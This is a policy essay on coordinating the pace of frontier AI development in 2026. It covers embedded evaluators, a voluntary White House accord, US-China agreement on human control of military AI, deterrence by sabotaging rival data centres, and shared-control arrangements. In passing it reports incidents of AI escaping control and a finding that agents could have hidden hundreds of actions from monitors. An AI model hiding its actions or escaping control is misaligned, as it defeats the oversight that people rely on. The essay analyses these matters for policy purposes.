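Amodei set out three steps in his September essay. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators ongoing access to its work, similar to the access an employee has. Companies in democracies would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match that commitment.

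This is the clearest case in 2026 of one rival following another. It also provides part of what a stable agreement needs, because an evaluator working inside the company could see when a training run was due to start and when it did. Amodei compares the role to that of the regulators who sometimes work inside banks. Unlike a bank regulator, however, an evaluator invited by the company can only report what it finds and has no power to punish the company. An open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", has even less force, because signing it gives nobody a right to inspect anything.

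Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. Competition law generally treats an agreement between competitors to produce less as an offence. It is also an obstacle for the boards in Critch's production web story.

Amodei also thinks that competition can reward restraint. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Anthropic calls this a race to the top. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds the recruitment story plausible but replies that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which encourages others to join that race as well as the race to the top. A company could set a good example without being in the lead. The recruitment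 story depends on a shortage of human researchers. If AI takes over their work, as premise 3 predicts, job candidates will have less influence over companies.

By November Amodei had concluded that only a law could make every company comply. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI's risks depend heavily on the choices of those who build and govern it. He wants the law to require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and the government to have the power to halt a model that is too dangerous. In an essay published the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to prove at each threshold that their safeguards are adequate. Altman and Brockman also want common standards, so that companies that take longer over safety do not lose out to those that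 hurry.

Their reasoning supports part of the argument from competition. They write that even perfectly aligned AI might be "vastly beyond our understanding" and therefore beyond our control. This is close to the distinction between nominal and effective control. Both of them have a strong commercial interest in building such systems.

A law would solve the problem of penalties, at least for companies in the United States, and Democratic victories in the midterm elections made one more likely, according to The Business Times. But a law could also strengthen the companies that are already ahead. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep out competitors. For example, if a law required a test that costs $500 million,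 only the largest developers could pay for it. Such a rule might slow the competition by reducing the number of competitors, which would make the first branch of the argument more likely and weaken the second.

The Trump administration preferred a voluntary arrangement. On 29 September six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI) signed a one-page accord at the White House. Under the accord, each company monitors its models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an external auditor checks the team, and a board committee reviews the results, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that at a meeting on 3 December the companies agreed to hire the auditor by the end of the year and said they would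 aim to have the committee meet by 31 January 2027.

Because the accord covers several rivals at once, none of them loses much by complying. But it has no formal means of enforcement, although Trump called it "morally binding". Each company hires its own auditor, and the main penalty for missing deadlines would be damage to its reputation.

Even if strictly enforced, the accord would cover only models that hack into other systems, help with biological or chemical weapons, or act in ways their developers did not intend. A model that always obeyed its owner could pass every audit, and the owner could still use it to ruin competitors, dismiss the workforce and buy up chips and land. Most of the year's pauses and pledges have the same gap, because they were responses to incidents in which AI escaped control, and they barely address who ends up with the resources. A company can also slow its next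 training run while raising more money than any rival. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public on 19 November, the largest listing in history according to UA.News, and announced its delay eleven days later.

### Washington and Beijing

An American law would not bind Chinese companies, so premise 5 also depends on what the American and Chinese governments can agree on. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that they held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September. During Xi Jinping's visit to the United States later that month, they agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to meet again in November (Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) describes the purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits). *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, gave 27 November as the date for the second round.

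An exchange of views does not limit anyone's AI programme, but the incident channel might do more. If runaway agents from an American company broke into a Chinese power grid, the Chinese government could use it to ask whether anyone had ordered the attack before deciding how to respond. That would make an accidental war less likely, though it would not stop either country from trying to get ahead of the other.

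Trump and Xi went further in Shenzhen in November, when they agreed, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. This is the only step of 2026 that bears directly on premise 3, the claim that rivals have to hand decisions to AI to keep up. If both armies kept people in charge, neither would lose speed relative to the other.

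However, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included the agreement. ("SI", or super intelligence, is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.) Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that they would still have to decide which operations count as major. Monitoring would be very hard because a missile launch looks the same from outside whether a general or a program ordered it. The rule as Bessent states it would also allow an officer to approve targets after 20 seconds each, as one Israeli officer described doing. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure might come to rely on machine recommendations unless both sides set clear limits. Liao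 also said the Chinese army wants AI in order to decide faster than its opponents.

The understanding could hold without inspectors if each government has its own reasons for keeping people in charge. Neither leader wants software to start a war on his behalf. But if rivals agree to do what they would have done anyway, that is no evidence that they could agree to give up something they want.

The two governments gave up very little on the competition itself. Bessent said that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. On 16 November, days before the summit, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. NDTV's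 *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* quotes Zhu Feng, a scholar at Nanjing University, who thought the friendly summit would not change America's basic choice to compete. Trump told an audience in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

Prominent Chinese experts were no keener to slow down. At a forum in Hong Kong after the two American essays appeared, Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI, put development first and favoured restrictions only on systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, head of an AI strategy research institute, said that evidence and market conditions should set the pace, rather than appeals from powerful people with interests at stake. He suggested treating AI like civil aviation, with safety standards and mandatory incident reporting.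 DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reports that the experts did welcome cooperation with the United States on safety.

Gong's suspicion has some basis. Amodei asked the industry to slow down and, in the same essay, supported three bills to tighten controls on exports of chips and other technology. An American can see these as parts of one plan, because a larger lead makes it safer to slow down, but to Beijing the plan means accepting permanent second place. Aviation-style rules are easier to agree on because a crash harms everybody and a safer aircraft does not weaken the other country.

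### Threatening to sabotage the leader

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies on threats rather than treaty promises. Its central idea is *mutual assured AI malfunction*. If a state tries to gain dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds, so a state that expects this has little reason to start. The rivals might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run, then attack a data centre's power supply or cooling, and finally bomb the data centre itself.

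The name is modelled on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the great powers are already in something like this position with AI, because large data centres are easy to damage and hard to defend. This kind of deterrence does not require states to trust each other or sign an agreement.

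The comparison with nuclear weapons fails because the timing of retaliation is different. A state can retaliate after a nuclear attack, so it does not need to know in advance what its enemy is planning. But it can no longer retaliate once a rival has a decisive strategic advantage, so it must recognise that the rival is seeking one while the project is still unfinished.

False alarms could make deterrence very dangerous. Suppose that five out of 100 large AI projects are real bids for dominance, and that spies recognise 90% of the real bids but also mistake 10% of the ordinary projects for bids. They will raise about 14 alarms, and about two-thirds of these will be false, so a state that attacked on every alarm would mostly be bombing ordinary projects.

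The strategy argues that projects on this scale leave many traces, because they need enormous data centres, thousands of people know something about them, and AI companies have been poor at keeping secrets. It also calls for rivals to allow inspections, perhaps with AI helping to check a project without revealing its secrets. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Outside evaluators with permission to look inside OpenAI found a way in which agents could have hidden hundreds of actions, so a foreign spy without that access might easily miss something important. But a state could learn a lot about a rival's plans just by reading what American companies publish.

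Better security would also weaken the deterrent. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and trains its sensitive models on isolated computers, and OpenAI has moved its riskiest training offline. Both had good reasons, but these measures would make it harder for a foreign government to secretly sabotage a training run. That government would then have to accept the project or use much cruder methods, such as missiles.

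The victim of an attack on a data centre might respond by striking something else, and the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. To reduce the risk of escalation, *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that states explain in advance which actions would bring which response, so that nobody mistakes limited sabotage for the start of a general war. It also recommends building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill few people. These measures would limit the damage if a state carried out its threat, but they don't settle whether a government would bomb a nuclear power over a project that might never work. A leader who doubts the threat will continue the project.

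Even if the threat is credible, an attack is hard to time. It hits an ordinary project if it comes too early, but if rivals wait too long, the leader's AI will already be helping to defend it. If sabotage delays the leader by three months and the leader has two years of work left, its rivals can repeat the attack and negotiate in between. If AI has cut the remaining work to six weeks, they may get only one attempt. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore want states to respond when a rival lets AI improve itself with little human involvement, well before anyone has built superintelligence.

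But companies are approaching this point gradually. Claude came to lead about a quarter of Anthropic's research within six months, and there was no obvious day on which a rival government should have acted. Governments could agree on a threshold, such as 50%, but they would then depend on the company's own measurements.

Even perfect deterrence would only prevent any one competitor from winning. States could keep competing just below the point at which their rivals would attack, and *Superintelligence Strategy* advises them to do so, for instance by making more chips and drones at home. The second branch of the argument assumes that nobody wins, so deterrence would not prevent the outcome it describes, and might even make that outcome more likely by prolonging the rivalry. Foreign sabotage also would not protect citizens from a faction in their own government whose AI was modest by world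 standards but far better than theirs.

Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, later wrote in a November 2026 essay quoted by VOA that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. He rejected any "handover" of society to AI. Threatening foreign data centres would not prevent a country from handing its own society over to AI.

### Who restrains the enforcer

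Binding rules need an enforcer, and the enforcer gains power. Suppose Congress lets the president halt any AI model that he considers too dangerous. He could use this power to stop a reckless company, but a dishonest president could also use it to stop every company except the one that supports him, citing evidence that nobody else was allowed to see. A treaty raises the same problem on a larger scale, because an agency that can stop the United States or China from training a model could presumably stop anyone from doing anything else it disliked.

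The simplest arrangement is a single enforcer, a singleton in Bostrom's sense. It could act quickly and would never have to negotiate with a partner that cheats. But if it stopped acting decently, nobody outside it could force it to change.

The political scientist Daniel Deudney describes an alternative that he calls *negarchy*. In *Bounding Power* (2007), he contrasts it with anarchy, in which nobody restrains anybody, and with hierarchy, in which one power restrains all the rest. In a negarchy, the members restrain each other so that neither anarchy nor hierarchy can develop. His main example is the United States before the Civil War. The states gave up the right to make war on each other but kept their own militias, and the constitution divided federal power between the president, Congress and the courts. The arrangement lasted about seventy years before it broke down over slavery, and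 it did nothing for the millions of enslaved people whom its members had agreed to leave without rights.

For AI, one country might host the data centres, another might supply chips that need regular permission to keep working, and several might have to approve any large training run. Each could then halt the system, and none could run it alone. Kaushik Basu, a former chief economist of the World Bank, made the related argument in September 2026 that several holders of power may restrain each other better than a single holder would restrain itself.

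To see when that is likely to be true, suppose five powers make their decisions independently. Each has a 10% chance of supporting an abuse of the enforcement system and a 10% chance of blocking an action that is needed.

| Who must approve an action | Chance that an abuse goes ahead | Chance that a needed action fails |
|---|---|---|
| **A single power** | 10% | 10% |
| **Any three of five** | 0.9% | 0.9% |
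| **All five** | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring a majority of five powers makes both abuse and failure to act less likely than relying on a single power. Requiring unanimity almost rules out abuse but often prevents the group from acting at all. These results depend heavily on the powers deciding independently. If two of the five always follow a third, the third decides everything, and majority rule offers no more protection than a single enforcer. Three powers could also agree to exploit the other two. People who live under none of the five have no say under any of these rules.

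Mutual restraint also requires the members to stay roughly equal. A member that found a way to make its own chips, or whose economy began to double every few months, could leave the arrangement and defy the rest. Deudney's solution therefore works only if premise 2 is false or somebody keeps it from becoming true, for example by limiting how much computing power each member may own.

Rivals could remove much of the reason to compete by owning AI projects together. In the *Racing to the Precipice* model, a team with an enmity of 1 gets nothing if its rival succeeds. If two such teams agree beforehand that the winner will get two-thirds of the prize and the loser one-third, losing is half as good as winning, which is the same as an enmity of 0.5. When each team knows only its own capability and the other assumptions stay the same, this lowers the risk of disaster from 33% to 19%. Equal shares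 would reduce the risk to zero in the model, because neither team would care who won.

But the winner has to hand over what it owes after it has won, when nobody may be able to force it to. This is Fearon's commitment problem again. Joint ownership avoids it only if the partners share physical control from the start, because legal ownership alone would give little protection against a partner with a decisive advantage. They could, for instance, keep the computers in several countries and require several of those countries to approve each use.

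In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would own or control the most dangerous nuclear activities in every country. The Americans would give up their bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted them to disarm first, and it also objected to losing its veto over punishments for violations. Each side had reason to fear that during the transition only the other would have bombs, and the talks failed. A joint AI project would face a similar difficulty, because the leader would have to share its models before it could be sure of its partners' good faith, and the others would have to open their data centres before they had a real share in control.

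If the partners got through that period, the project's managers would hold the most powerful AI in the world and have no outside competitor. The partners would need to divide authority within the project for the same reasons that Deudney wants to divide it between states. They would also have to decide who owns the shares. If only governments and existing investors do, a farmer in a country that never joined would still depend on their generosity. The owners could give every person in the world a share and a vote that no majority could take away, but they would have to do it while they still had rivals. No agreement that companies or governments reached in 2026 included such a provision.
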